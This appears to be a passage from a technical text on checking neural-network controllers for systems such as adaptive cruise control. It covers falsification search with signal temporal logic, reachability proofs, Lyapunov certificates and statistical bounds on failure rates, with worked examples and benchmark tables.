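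The clearest advantage of interpretable controllers is that they are easier to repair. An engineer can change the command at the end of one branch of a decision tree without affecting the other branches, but retraining a neural network to correct one command may change others. An outsider can also check a short rule without trusting the developers, whereas relying on test results requires trusting the people who designed and ran the tests. A controller's written reasons for its actions are risky to use in such checks, because an assessor may find them convincing even if they had no influence on the car.

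However, some conventional controllers are also too complex to read. A model predictive controller with a linear model, a quadratic objective and limits on each command has a control law made of linear pieces, one for each combination of limits that can apply at the same time. If it plans 20 steps ahead and each step's command can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, there are $3^{20}$ conceivable combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Only some of them occur in practice, but engineers still could not read the law piece by piece, just as they could not read a network.

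A large model predictive controller is hard to interpret, but it is still easier to examine than a neural network. Engineers can inspect the prediction behind each command and check whether the optimisation converged on a solution. Yoshioka and Hashimoto point out that learned controllers have no established equivalent of this convergence check. Convergence shows that the computer solved the problem it was given, but not that the engineers gave it the right problem.

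PID controllers for cruise control already follow a rule that people can read. Requiring such a rule would exclude most camera-based driving systems, because nobody can fully specify their task. A safety case for these systems has to rely mainly on outcomes, and saliency maps, coverage measures and written explanations are most useful for choosing what to test.

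## Searching for failures in simulation

A learned cruise control may brake too late only once in the thousands of times another car cuts in, so engineers who simulate ordinary traffic would see it pass almost every test. In falsification, a program uses the result of each simulated drive to choose a more dangerous one, until it finds a violation or reaches its computing limit. Engineers write the requirement as a formula that measures how close each drive came to failing, so that the program can compare two drives that both pass.

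### From a requirement to a number

Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. For a 50-second drive, the requirement that the gap $d$ never falls below the safe distance becomes

$$\varphi = \Box_{[0,50]}\,\bigl(d(t) \ge d_{\text{safe}}(t)\bigr)$$

The square means "always", and its subscript gives the period in seconds. A diamond, $\Diamond$, means "at some time in the period". Engineers can also join conditions with "and", "or", "not" and "until".

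The robustness value $\rho$ measures by how much a drive satisfies the formula. For a single comparison at one moment, it is the margin, here $d - d_{\text{safe}}$. "Always" takes the smallest value in the period and "at some time" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For the cruise control this gives

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 50}\bigl(d(t) - d_{\text{safe}}(t)\bigr)$$

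Suppose the ego car is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind a lead car that holds 20 m/s. The ego car keeps its speed for two seconds and then brakes at 2 m/s² until the speeds match. With the MathWorks safe distance of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, the drive looks like this:

| Time | Ego speed | Gap | Safe distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m/s | 60.0 m | 45.0 m | 15.0 m |
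| 1 s | 25 m/s | 55.0 m | 45.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 2 s | 25 m/s | 50.0 m | 45.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 3 s | 23 m/s | 46.0 m | 42.2 m | 3.8 m |
| 4 s | 21 m/s | 44.0 m | 39.4 m | 4.6 m |
| 4.5 s | 20 m/s | 43.8 m | 38.0 m | 5.8 m |

The robustness value stays at 3.8 metres after the third second. The gap keeps shrinking, but the safe distance shrinks faster because the car is slowing down.

If the car starts braking one second later, the margin is 5 metres smaller throughout braking, and the robustness value is −1.2 metres. A negative value means that the drive violates the requirement, which can happen far from a crash. In this drive, the cars never come closer than 38 metres. Under Ben Othmane and colleagues' stricter safe distance, both drives would violate the requirement from the start.

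Formulas can be nested. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, also require a cruise control to recover quickly:

$$\Box_{[0,50]}\bigl(\neg\psi \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,1]}\,\psi\bigr)$$

Here $\psi$ means that the gap exceeds the safe distance by at least 0.2 metres. Whenever $\psi$ becomes false, it must become true again within a second. The late-braking drive also fails this requirement, because its margin takes about 2.3 seconds to recover.

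The score can be a poor guide. If a requirement uses "and" to join a gap in metres with an engine speed in revolutions per minute, its score is the smaller of the two parts' scores, so the engine speed, which has larger numbers, may rarely affect it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a different problem with gears. Because a gear is a whole number, many different inputs get the same score, and the program cannot use it to determine which change brought it closer to a violation.

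### The search loop

An input is whatever the engineers let the program vary. In Song and colleagues' cruise control, it is the acceleration of the lead car. Since a freely varying signal has infinitely many values, the program sets it at a few control points and fills in the values between them. In a benchmark used by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, and each input consists of seven throttle values and three brake values. The program therefore searches among lists of ten numbers. It repeats these steps:

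1. Propose an input, usually a random one at first.
2. Simulate the whole control loop with that input.
3. Calculate the robustness value of the resulting drive.
4. If the value is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
5. If the budget is used up, stop without a counterexample. Otherwise, use the scores so far to propose an input that may score lower.

In the speed benchmark, applying full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, for a score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout reaches 120.2 and scores about −0.2. A pass-or-fail check would give the first drive the same result as one in which the car never moved.

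Search methods differ mainly in how they propose the next input. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated annealing in detail. The program changes the current input slightly and always keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. It accepts a rise of 0.5 about 61 per cent of the time when $T$ is 1, and less than 1 per cent when $T$ is 0.1. Because $T$ falls during the search, the program can leave an unpromising area early on and later concentrates on small improvements.

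A single counterexample disproves the claim that the simulated system always meets a safety requirement. If the controller and simulator are deterministic and kept unchanged, engineers can reproduce the failure exactly. But the share of searches that find a failure doesn't measure how often the system would fail on the road, because the search program is designed to find difficult traffic.

### Nine systems with conventional and learned controllers

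Song and colleagues collected nine systems from seven industrial domains. Each system came with a conventional controller, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train additional controllers for the same plants. They chose systems that were open-source, well documented and complex enough to resemble industrial ones.

| System | Conventional controller | Hard safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
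| Adaptive cruise control | Model predictive | Gap at least the safe distance |
| Lane keeping | Model predictive | Error at most 0.85 |
| Automatic parking | Model predictive | Error at most 1 |
| Chemical reactor | Model predictive | Error at most 0.5 from 25 to 30 s |
| Rocket landing | Model predictive | Error at most 0.5 in the last 0.2 s |
| Engine fuel control | PI with feedforward | Air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of target |
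| Wind turbine | PID with lookup table | Angle at most 14.2 from 30 to 630 s |
| Steam condenser | PID | Pressure error at most 0.5 from 30 to 35 s |
| Water tank | PID | Level error at most 0.2 in three one-second periods |

Every controller was first run on 100 random inputs. On hard safety, the conventional controllers were comparable to or better than the learned ones in seven of the nine systems. The exceptions were the steam condenser and the water tank, where the PID controllers oscillated and briefly overshot the limit, while the learned controllers gave steady commands. The learned controllers did worse in parking and on the wind turbine.

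The learned controllers looked better on other measures. They kept the average error low in seven systems, compared with five for the conventional controllers, and held a steady state well in all eight systems that required it. However, one of the learned parking controllers recovered very well from disturbances but broke the hard safety limit. Song and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning has difficulty with several requirements at once, because the reward for one can outweigh the reward for another.

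They also checked that controllers did not pass by doing almost nothing. A cruise control that never moves the car will always keep its distance, so one requirement was that the car reach at least 1 m/s at some point. Every controller met requirements of this kind.

For every system, at least one controller met the hard safety requirement in all 100 random runs. Random runs therefore could not distinguish among the better controllers, so Song and colleagues turned to falsification.

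### What four search methods found

They used two methods from the Breach toolbox (Global Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES) and two from the S-TaLiRo toolbox (simulated annealing and SOAR). Each method had 30 trials per controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial. These are the numbers of trials that found a violation of the hard safety requirement in six of the systems. DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and A2C are reinforcement learning algorithms.

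| System | Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| | DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| | SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | Conventional | 30 | 27 | 24 | 30 |
| | DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PPO | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| | A2C | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| | SAC | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Fuel control | Conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
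| | DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | Conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| | DDPG, PPO and TD3, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steam condenser | Conventional | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| | DDPG, PPO and A2C, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking | Conventional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | DDPG and TD3, each | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The choice of learning algorithm seems to matter as much as the choice between a learned and a conventional controller. In cruise control, the searches found violations in 41 of 120 trials with TD3, 21 with the conventional controller and 2 with DDPG. In lane keeping, they found violations in nearly every trial with PPO and in none with DDPG. But DDPG failed every trial in parking, so it is not a safe choice in general. The results in the table are for individual trained controllers, and retraining the same algorithm with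 a different random seed might change the order.

The conventional steam-condenser controller and both learned parking controllers failed in the first simulation of every trial. Song and colleagues had planned to search only systems that showed no violation in the random runs, but these three needed no search. Their scores of 30 out of 30 show that the controllers are bad, but do not measure how well the search methods work.

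### Combining the two kinds of controller

For four of the systems, Song and colleagues also built three kinds of hybrids of a conventional controller and a learned one. The first switches between the two according to the situation, for instance using whichever one recovers better when the error is large. The second picks one at random, every 0.1 seconds or every second, and the third averages their commands. The table adds up the results of all four search methods, so each entry is out of 120 trials.

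| Controller | Cruise control | Fuel control | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional alone | 21 | 20 | 118 |
| Switching by situation | 13 | 0 | 25 |
| Random choice every 0.1 s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice every 1 s | 5 | 59 | 90 |
| Average of both commands | 6 | 0 | 1 |

No search found a failure in any hybrid controller for the water tank. Song and colleagues recommend switching by situation, which they judged best in most cases across all their measures. The table does not support that preference on hard safety alone, because averaging and random choice every 0.1 seconds both produced fewer violations than switching by situation in cruise control and the reactor. The plant probably responds too slowly to follow commands that change ten times a second, so rapid random switching has much the same effect as averaging.

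In the reactor, the searches found no failures in any of the learned controllers when these ran alone. A hybrid controller that switched between controllers according to the situation did better than the conventional controller but worse than a learned one used throughout. An analyst should therefore test a hybrid as a new controller, even if each part has passed its own tests.

### When a search finds nothing

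In the six systems above, the searches found failures in five of the six conventional controllers and ten of the 18 learned ones. Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods fail to handle several learned controllers, and they call for new methods designed for such controllers. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the other eight learned controllers may have failures that the searches missed or may satisfy the requirement.

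In the chemical reactor, the second explanation is more likely. The same four methods found failures in the conventional controller in 118 of 120 trials, typically after 35 to 60 simulations, so they clearly work for this plant and requirement. They found no failures in 360 trials on the three learned controllers. A network could still fail in some small region where a conventional controller would not, but these results give no evidence of such a region.

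A search that finds no failures can be misleading, as the TD3 cruise control shows. Simulated annealing and SOAR found none in 60 trials totaling up to 18,000 simulations, while Nelder–Mead broke the same controller in 25 of 30 trials. An analyst who had only the toolbox with annealing and SOAR would have called it safe. The reverse happened with the conventional fuel controller, which only annealing and SOAR broke. Song and colleagues note that every method missed some controller that another method could break. The results are good evidence against relying on a single search method, but they don't show that missed failures are specific to learned controllers.

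An analyst can check the search by planting a fault. For a cruise control, this could mean delaying every braking command by half a second or testing a version of the network saved partway through training. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find problems in the finished controller is only weak evidence that the controller is safe. The planted fault should be hard to find, because almost any method will catch a controller that fails everywhere.

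When a trial finds no failure, the lowest robustness value it reached is also informative. If the value was still falling when the budget ran out, the search needs more simulations. If many trials from different starting points level off at a margin of 8 metres, the controller is more likely to be sound. A success count alone, such as 0 out of 30, doesn't show this difference. For small networks and simple plants, a mathematical proof can sometimes establish that the simulated system has no failures.

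### Newer search methods

Shi and colleagues found further evidence that a search can miss violations that exist. They tested eight learned controllers, all trained with DDPG, using simulated annealing from the toolbox PSY-TaLiRo. Simulated annealing found no violations on a pendulum, a lane-keeping system or a platoon of eight cars, but their own method, Synthify, found violations of the same requirements in every trial.

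Synthify builds a proxy that imitates the network, a short program made of one or a few linear controllers. It searches for violations with the fast proxy in control and then repeats each suspicious run with the real network. If the network passes, the violation was spurious, and Synthify adjusts the proxy. This happened about twice per system on average over 50 trials. On the five systems where both methods succeeded, Synthify found a violation in 2.6 seconds on average, compared with 33.2 seconds for PSY-TaLiRo.

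Other methods imitate the controlled system as a whole. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) tests one such method on a magnet that floats above a coil while a neural network controls the current. A second network learns the system's equations of motion from a few recorded runs, and another program turns them into an explicit formula. An optimiser uses the formula to calculate the input with the lowest robustness value, which is then checked in the original simulation. For two requirements on how quickly the magnet must settle, the method found a violation within four rounds in all ten repetitions. In one example, the formula predicted a robustness value of −2.13 and the original simulation gave −2.01.

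FalsifAI also uses the controller's internal activity to guide its search. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), it was the first falsification method to use coverage of a neural network controller. An outer loop collects inputs that produce new patterns of activity in the network over time, and an inner loop searches near them for lower robustness values. Zheng and colleagues warn that neural coverage alone is limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. This objection applies less to FalsifAI, which uses coverage only to choose where to search and still evaluates each run against the requirement. Xie and colleagues' Mosaic instead guides the search with a simplified model of the system.

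Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a large language model. Their LLM-Falsifier gives the model the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, the results of recent simulations and the moment at which each simulation came closest to a violation. The names can help a great deal. In the speed benchmark, a small model that received only numbered inputs and scores needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one run out of ten. When it was also given the speed limit and told which inputs were throttle and brake, it needed 1.4 simulations on average and never failed.

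They compared LLM-Falsifier with tools from a 2025 competition, using results reported by Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. LLM-Falsifier ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements, mostly for systems with conventional controllers. The results were much more mixed on four requirements for systems with neural network controllers. The table gives successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets. FReaK, the strongest competitor, learns a linear model of the system and calculates its worst case.

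| Requirement | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet settles, tighter tolerance | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Magnet settles, looser tolerance | 10 (30.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Magnet follows a set sequence | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Steam condenser pressure | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

LLM-Falsifier had only 100 simulations per run, while the others had up to 1,500, so with more simulations it might have caught up on some requirements. But even random inputs did better on the first requirement. On the third requirement, LLM-Falsifier succeeded at the first simulation every time. A smaller model that received no names did so too, so knowledge of physics was probably not the reason. The first guess may have been a regular input that random sampling almost never produces.

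FReaK found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement after about 45 simulations, while ten random searches found none in up to 15,000 simulations altogether. Its results also weaken Song and colleagues' general conclusion, because by 2025 an existing tool could reliably find violations of all four of these requirements. They do not show whether the controllers for which Song and colleagues found no violations meet their requirements, because those were different networks.

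### How a search can mislead

A search can find only the failures that the simulator can produce. If the real brakes respond later than the simulated ones, as in the earlier cut-in example, the search may find no violations even though the controller is dangerous. The opposite error, a violation that exists only in simulation, is easier to correct because engineers can replay the input in a more detailed simulator or on a test track. Replaying counterexamples doesn't reveal failures that the simulator can't produce, so engineers also need to compare ordinary simulated runs with measurements from the plant.

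The search also misses any hazard that the formula leaves out. For example, a formula about the gap ahead will not penalise a cruise control that brakes fully on an open road with a lorry close behind. Each hazard from the earlier STPA example needs a formula, and the simulator has to include the vehicle behind.

Engineers can also set the input limits too loosely, so that the search tries inputs that could never occur in service. Kötz and colleagues' method made the magnet controller fail by changing the target position so rapidly that the magnet never had time to settle. Any controller would fail if the target jumped often enough, so such a counterexample may show only that the limits are too loose. For a cruise control, the limits should at least rule out a lead car that brakes harder than its tyres allow.

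A search misses real failures when the limits on its inputs are too tight. Shi and colleagues drew both the training data and the search inputs from the same predefined ranges and did not study anything outside them. A search within the training range can't show how a controller handles distribution shift, such as the cut-ins that Lin and colleagues left out of training.

Finally, a search may use its whole budget on one easy violation. Shi and colleagues tested a self-driving car with limits on its heading and its distance from the centre of the road. PSY-TaLiRo found violations in 96 per cent of the car's trials, but on average they covered only one of the two limits. Across all eight systems tested, PSY-TaLiRo covered 35 per cent of the individual limits and Synthify covered 84 per cent. Synthify targets one limit in each search, chosen at random nine times out of ten. When Shi and colleagues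 made it search all the limits together, it still found a violation in every trial, but coverage dropped to 46 per cent. Engineers who stop after fixing the first failure may therefore leave others in place, so they should search for violations of each limit separately and repeat the searches after retraining.

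## Proof and statistical testing

A falsification program simulates one drive at a time, so it can always miss a failure. A proof covers every drive that starts within a given set of states. Statistical testing gives an upper limit on how often failures occur but doesn't rule them out. Engineers can use proof and statistical testing on a frozen controller, but both depend on conditions that somebody has to check on the real plant.

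### Following a set of states round the loop

Reachability analysis sends a whole set of states through the control loop at once. For a cruise control, the set might contain every gap between 79 and 100 metres, combined with a narrow range of speeds for both cars. A program repeats these steps:

1. Calculate limits on the commands that the network could give for any state in the set.
2. Push the set through the plant model with those commands. The new set must contain every state that the cars could reach by the next control step, and the program also encloses the states in between.
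3. Check whether any of these states are unsafe, which here means a gap below the safe distance.
4. If none are, start again from the new set, until the analysis has covered the required time.

The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, because exact shapes would take too long to compute. If these over-approximations contain no unsafe states, the modelled cars can't reach one. An overlap with the unsafe states doesn't prove that the cars can reach one, because the overlapping part may contain only states that they never reach. The tool must then try a more precise calculation or report an inconclusive result.

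Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get these limits. It keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Many networks use the function ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and passes on positive inputs unchanged. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is also between 0 and 1, and $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives

$$[0,1] - [0,1] = [0-1,\; 1-0] = [-1,1]$$

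The intervals do not record that both terms come from the same $x$, so the calculation allows one term to be 0 while the other is 1.

This slack grows quickly in a control loop, because the plant and the controller both respond to the same state. Suppose a car's speed is wrong by up to 1 m/s in either direction, and a proportional controller with a gain of 0.5 corrects it ten times a second. Each step removes 5 per cent of the error:

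$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.05\,e_t = 0.95\,e_t$$

After five seconds, the actual error is at most 0.08 m/s. Interval arithmetic treats $e_t$ and $0.05\,e_t$ as separate quantities and adds their widths, so its bound on the error grows by 5 per cent per step and reaches 11.5 m/s. The proof would fail even though the controller works.

A star set avoids this by writing every quantity in terms of shared variables:

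$$\{\,c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d\,\}$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the set, the columns of $V$ are the directions in which the state can vary, and the inequalities limit the variables $\alpha$. In the speed example, the error is $\alpha$ and the correction is $0.05\,\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. Subtracting the correction from the error gives exactly $0.95\,\alpha$. Similarly, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ becomes $\alpha - \alpha$, which is 0.

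ReLU causes more trouble when its input could be either negative or positive. An exact analysis cuts the star in two, with one piece for each case. Every further undecided unit can double the number of pieces, so 20 of them could produce about a million. A cheaper method keeps one star and adds a new variable $y$ for the unit's output. If the input $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the limits on $y$ are

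$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}$$

For inputs between −1 and 1, these limits allow an output of up to 0.5 at $x = 0$, where the true output is 0. This reintroduces some slack, but much less than intervals do, because the limits on $y$ still depend on $x$. Engineers can reduce the slack further by dividing the starting set into smaller boxes, since each box leaves fewer units undecided, but each box needs its own analysis.

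### What tools could prove in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition in proving properties of whole control loops that contain neural networks. Four tools attempted 12 benchmark systems with 2 to 12 plant states. The networks had at most about a thousand units and five hidden layers. The table gives run times for successful proofs by three of the tools.

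| System | Plant states | Network layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Simple car reaching a target | 4 | 1 of 500 units | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
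| Quadrotor (four-rotor drone) | 12 | 3 of 64 units | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | no proof | no result | no proof |

Most benchmarks include several requirements or controllers. CORA settled 21 of the 23 cases in its results, with 14 proofs and 7 violations, although one proof covers a smaller starting set than the benchmark specifies. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of 22.

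Every tool proved the cruise control safe, including the fourth, immrax, which took 0.1 seconds. But the scenario is very mild. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and about 2 m/s faster than the ego car, then brakes at about 2 m/s². The proof covers the next five seconds. An ego car that held its speed would still be more than 60 metres behind at the end, which is beyond the safe distance of 52 metres. A network that never braked could therefore pass, so the proof is no evidence that the controller brakes early enough.

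The starting set is also small, with 0.2 m/s between the lowest and highest speed of each car. Covering speeds from 0 to 36 m/s for both cars and gaps up to 210 metres with boxes of this size would take about 324,000 proofs, or 11 days at three seconds each. That is feasible, but it would cover only one braking manoeuvre and one set speed. Many of the boxes with shorter gaps would be harder to prove safe, and in some the car could not avoid a violation.

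The number of plant states is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove a system safe. Spacecraft docking has only four, and its simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's calculated set of reachable states kept growing. JuliaReach completed a proof for starting speeds covering half the required range. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, whose speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. The missing proof is not evidence that the spacecraft is dangerous.

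The way a controller is trained can make it easier to prove safe. For the robot avoiding an obstacle, one network was trained on sets of states instead of single states. CORA completed its proof about 180 times faster for this network than for the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 25 boxes for the set-trained network and 640 for the ordinary one.

### From single commands to whole flights

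Much early work on proofs about neural networks used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, takes five measurements and scores five possible advisories. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that the original checks took seconds to days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 of the properties and finding violations of the other 47.

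These properties restrict a single advisory, so proving all of them would not show that two aircraft stay apart. One of Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks, VerticalCAS, tests the whole loop. Its networks advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically over ten steps. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet a second, the tools proved the system safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation if the pilot chose the least favourable one.

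Proof tools also make mistakes. In Ladner and colleagues' competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed violation with a valid example. One early-stage tool did this 955 times, and the overall winner did it once. Rounding is another difficulty, because many methods assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that others can check. Until then, an assessor has good reason to ask for the same result from two independent tools.

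### Lyapunov certificates

A reachability proof covers a fixed period, such as five seconds, while a Lyapunov certificate can cover unlimited time. The certificate is a function $V$ of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else in a chosen region, and that decreases as the system moves. A system that starts where $V$ is below some level can therefore never reach a state where $V$ is above that level.

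Suppose a lead car holds its speed and the ego car should follow at a fixed gap. Let $e$ be the gap error and $w$ the rate at which the gap is changing. If the controller commands an acceleration of $0.25\,e + w$ and the car responds instantly, a suitable function is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{4}e^2 + w^2, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = -2w^2$$

$V$ never rises. If the gap starts at its target but is shrinking by 1 m/s, $V$ starts at 1, so $e^2/4$ can never exceed 1 and the gap never gets more than 2 metres too short, however long the drive lasts. This is enough to prove the safety limit, but proving that the gap returns to its target takes one more step, because $V$ stops falling for an instant whenever $w$ is zero.

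Developers usually have no obvious formula for $V$ when the controller is a neural network, so they train a second network to serve as $V$. A verification tool then looks for a state in the region where $V$ fails to fall. If the tool finds one, the developers can add it to the training data and train again. If the tool proves that no such state exists, they have a certificate.

The competition included a benchmark of this kind for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Two tools settled all 80 checks, proving 68 and finding violations in 12, while two others found some of the violations but proved nothing. The drone's equations of motion contain sines and cosines, which are hard for these tools, so the benchmark replaces them with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and its error still has to be accounted for.

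Another benchmark uses certificates meant to prove that a system stays within a safe region, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 checks, and half of the certificates failed, so a trained certificate is weak evidence of safety until someone has verified it.

### What a proof leaves to be checked

Small differences between the model and the plant can reverse a result. One of Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks is a pendulum whose angle must enter a safe range within half a second and stay there. Three tools proved that it does so with a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can analyse only a controller that responds continuously, and under continuous control the pendulum missed the safe range. An engineer might well have assumed that the proof still held, because faster control would normally seem safer.

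Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe the step from the model to the real system as an implication. If the model satisfies the guarantee and all the assumptions hold, the real system does too. If an assumption fails, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the real system.

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems published between 2014 and 2024. Assumptions about the model made up 54 per cent of those they classified, and assumptions about sensing and perception only 8.5 per cent. Papers rarely stated assumptions specific to neural networks, even when a network was part of the system. Many safety guarantees held only for particular starting states. The percentages cover only stated assumptions and don't show which ones fail in practice.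 Li and colleagues note that some timing and perception assumptions may be implicit in the models.

The cruise control proof rests on assumptions that engineers would have to check on the car:

| Assumption in the proof | Check on the real car |
|---|---|
| The gap and speeds start within the stated ranges | Record how often traffic creates other starting states |
| Acceleration approaches the command with a time constant of 0.5 s | Measure braking with a full load, worn brakes and a wet road |
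| The network receives the exact gap and speeds | Compare the radar with a more accurate instrument |
| A new command arrives every 0.1 s | Log delays and missed updates under full computing load |
| The lead car brakes at about 2 m/s² | Compare with recorded traffic, including emergency stops |

Engineers can build some of these uncertainties into the proof. If the radar may be wrong by 2 metres, the tool can bound the network's commands over a range of gaps widened to include that error. A wider range makes the bounds looser, though, so the tool may return "unknown" where it had previously found a proof. The proof also needs a precise limit on missing measurements, such as at most two losses in any ten consecutive readings, because no one can test a vague assumption like "the radar is reliable".

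A PID controller needs the same checks. Its formula makes the proof easier, but worn brakes and radar errors affect it just as much.

### Counting hours without a failure

Statistical testing needs no model of the network or the plant. Engineers run the system in representative conditions and count dangerous failures. Suppose these occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The largest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures satisfies

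$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$ per hour. This means that if the rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in that time. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below $3/n$.

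If the target is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the highest failure rate in the SIL 3 range for continuous operation, the test needs 30 million failure-free hours. That is about 3,400 years for one car running day and night, or a year for about 82,000 cars each driving an hour a day. A single failure, even one due to chance, raises the requirement to about 47 million hours.

This problem is older than learned controllers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 units on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing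 Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be justified scientifically.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could save time by extrapolating from their progress in removing bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less convincing for a network, because retraining can create new failures while removing old ones.

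Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the corresponding calculation for automated cars. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, these would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Large fleets have since changed what is practical, but the formula is the same.

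### Why old hours may not count

Test results apply only to the controller and environment tested. Retraining changes which situations are dangerous, and distribution shift changes how often those situations occur. Either can make the results misleading, even if the controller never failed during the test.

Suppose a fleet has driven 30 million hours without a dangerous failure and has met one sharp cut-in every 1,000 hours. It has handled 30,000 cut-ins, so the chance of failure in each is below about 1 in 10,000. The manufacturer then introduces the car in a city where sharp cut-ins are 20 times as common. The upper limit on failures from cut-ins is now about two per million hours, 20 times the original target. The limit per cut-in remains useful if the new cut-ins are like the old ones. If drivers in this city also leave shorter gaps, the 30,000 earlier cases may not be relevant at all.

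Retraining is harder to allow for, because the old network's hours count for the new one only if the differences between the two can be bounded. Proof tools might help. According to Ladner and colleagues, the new version of the standard format for proof problems can describe properties that involve more than one network. Developers could try to prove that the new network never brakes less than the old one in the same state. Such a proof would not rule out braking too hard with a car close behind, and it would not let developers simply carry over the old hours.

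### Ways to need fewer hours

Simulation can accumulate test hours faster than real time. Lin and colleagues' training program ran about 45 times faster, and at that speed a thousand desktop computers would simulate 30 million hours in four weeks. Butler and Finelli considered accelerated testing, but thought that real-time software usually leaves the computer little capacity to run faster. That no longer holds for a small network and a simple car model. However, when the hours are simulated, the $3/n$ limit applies only to failures that the simulator can produce.

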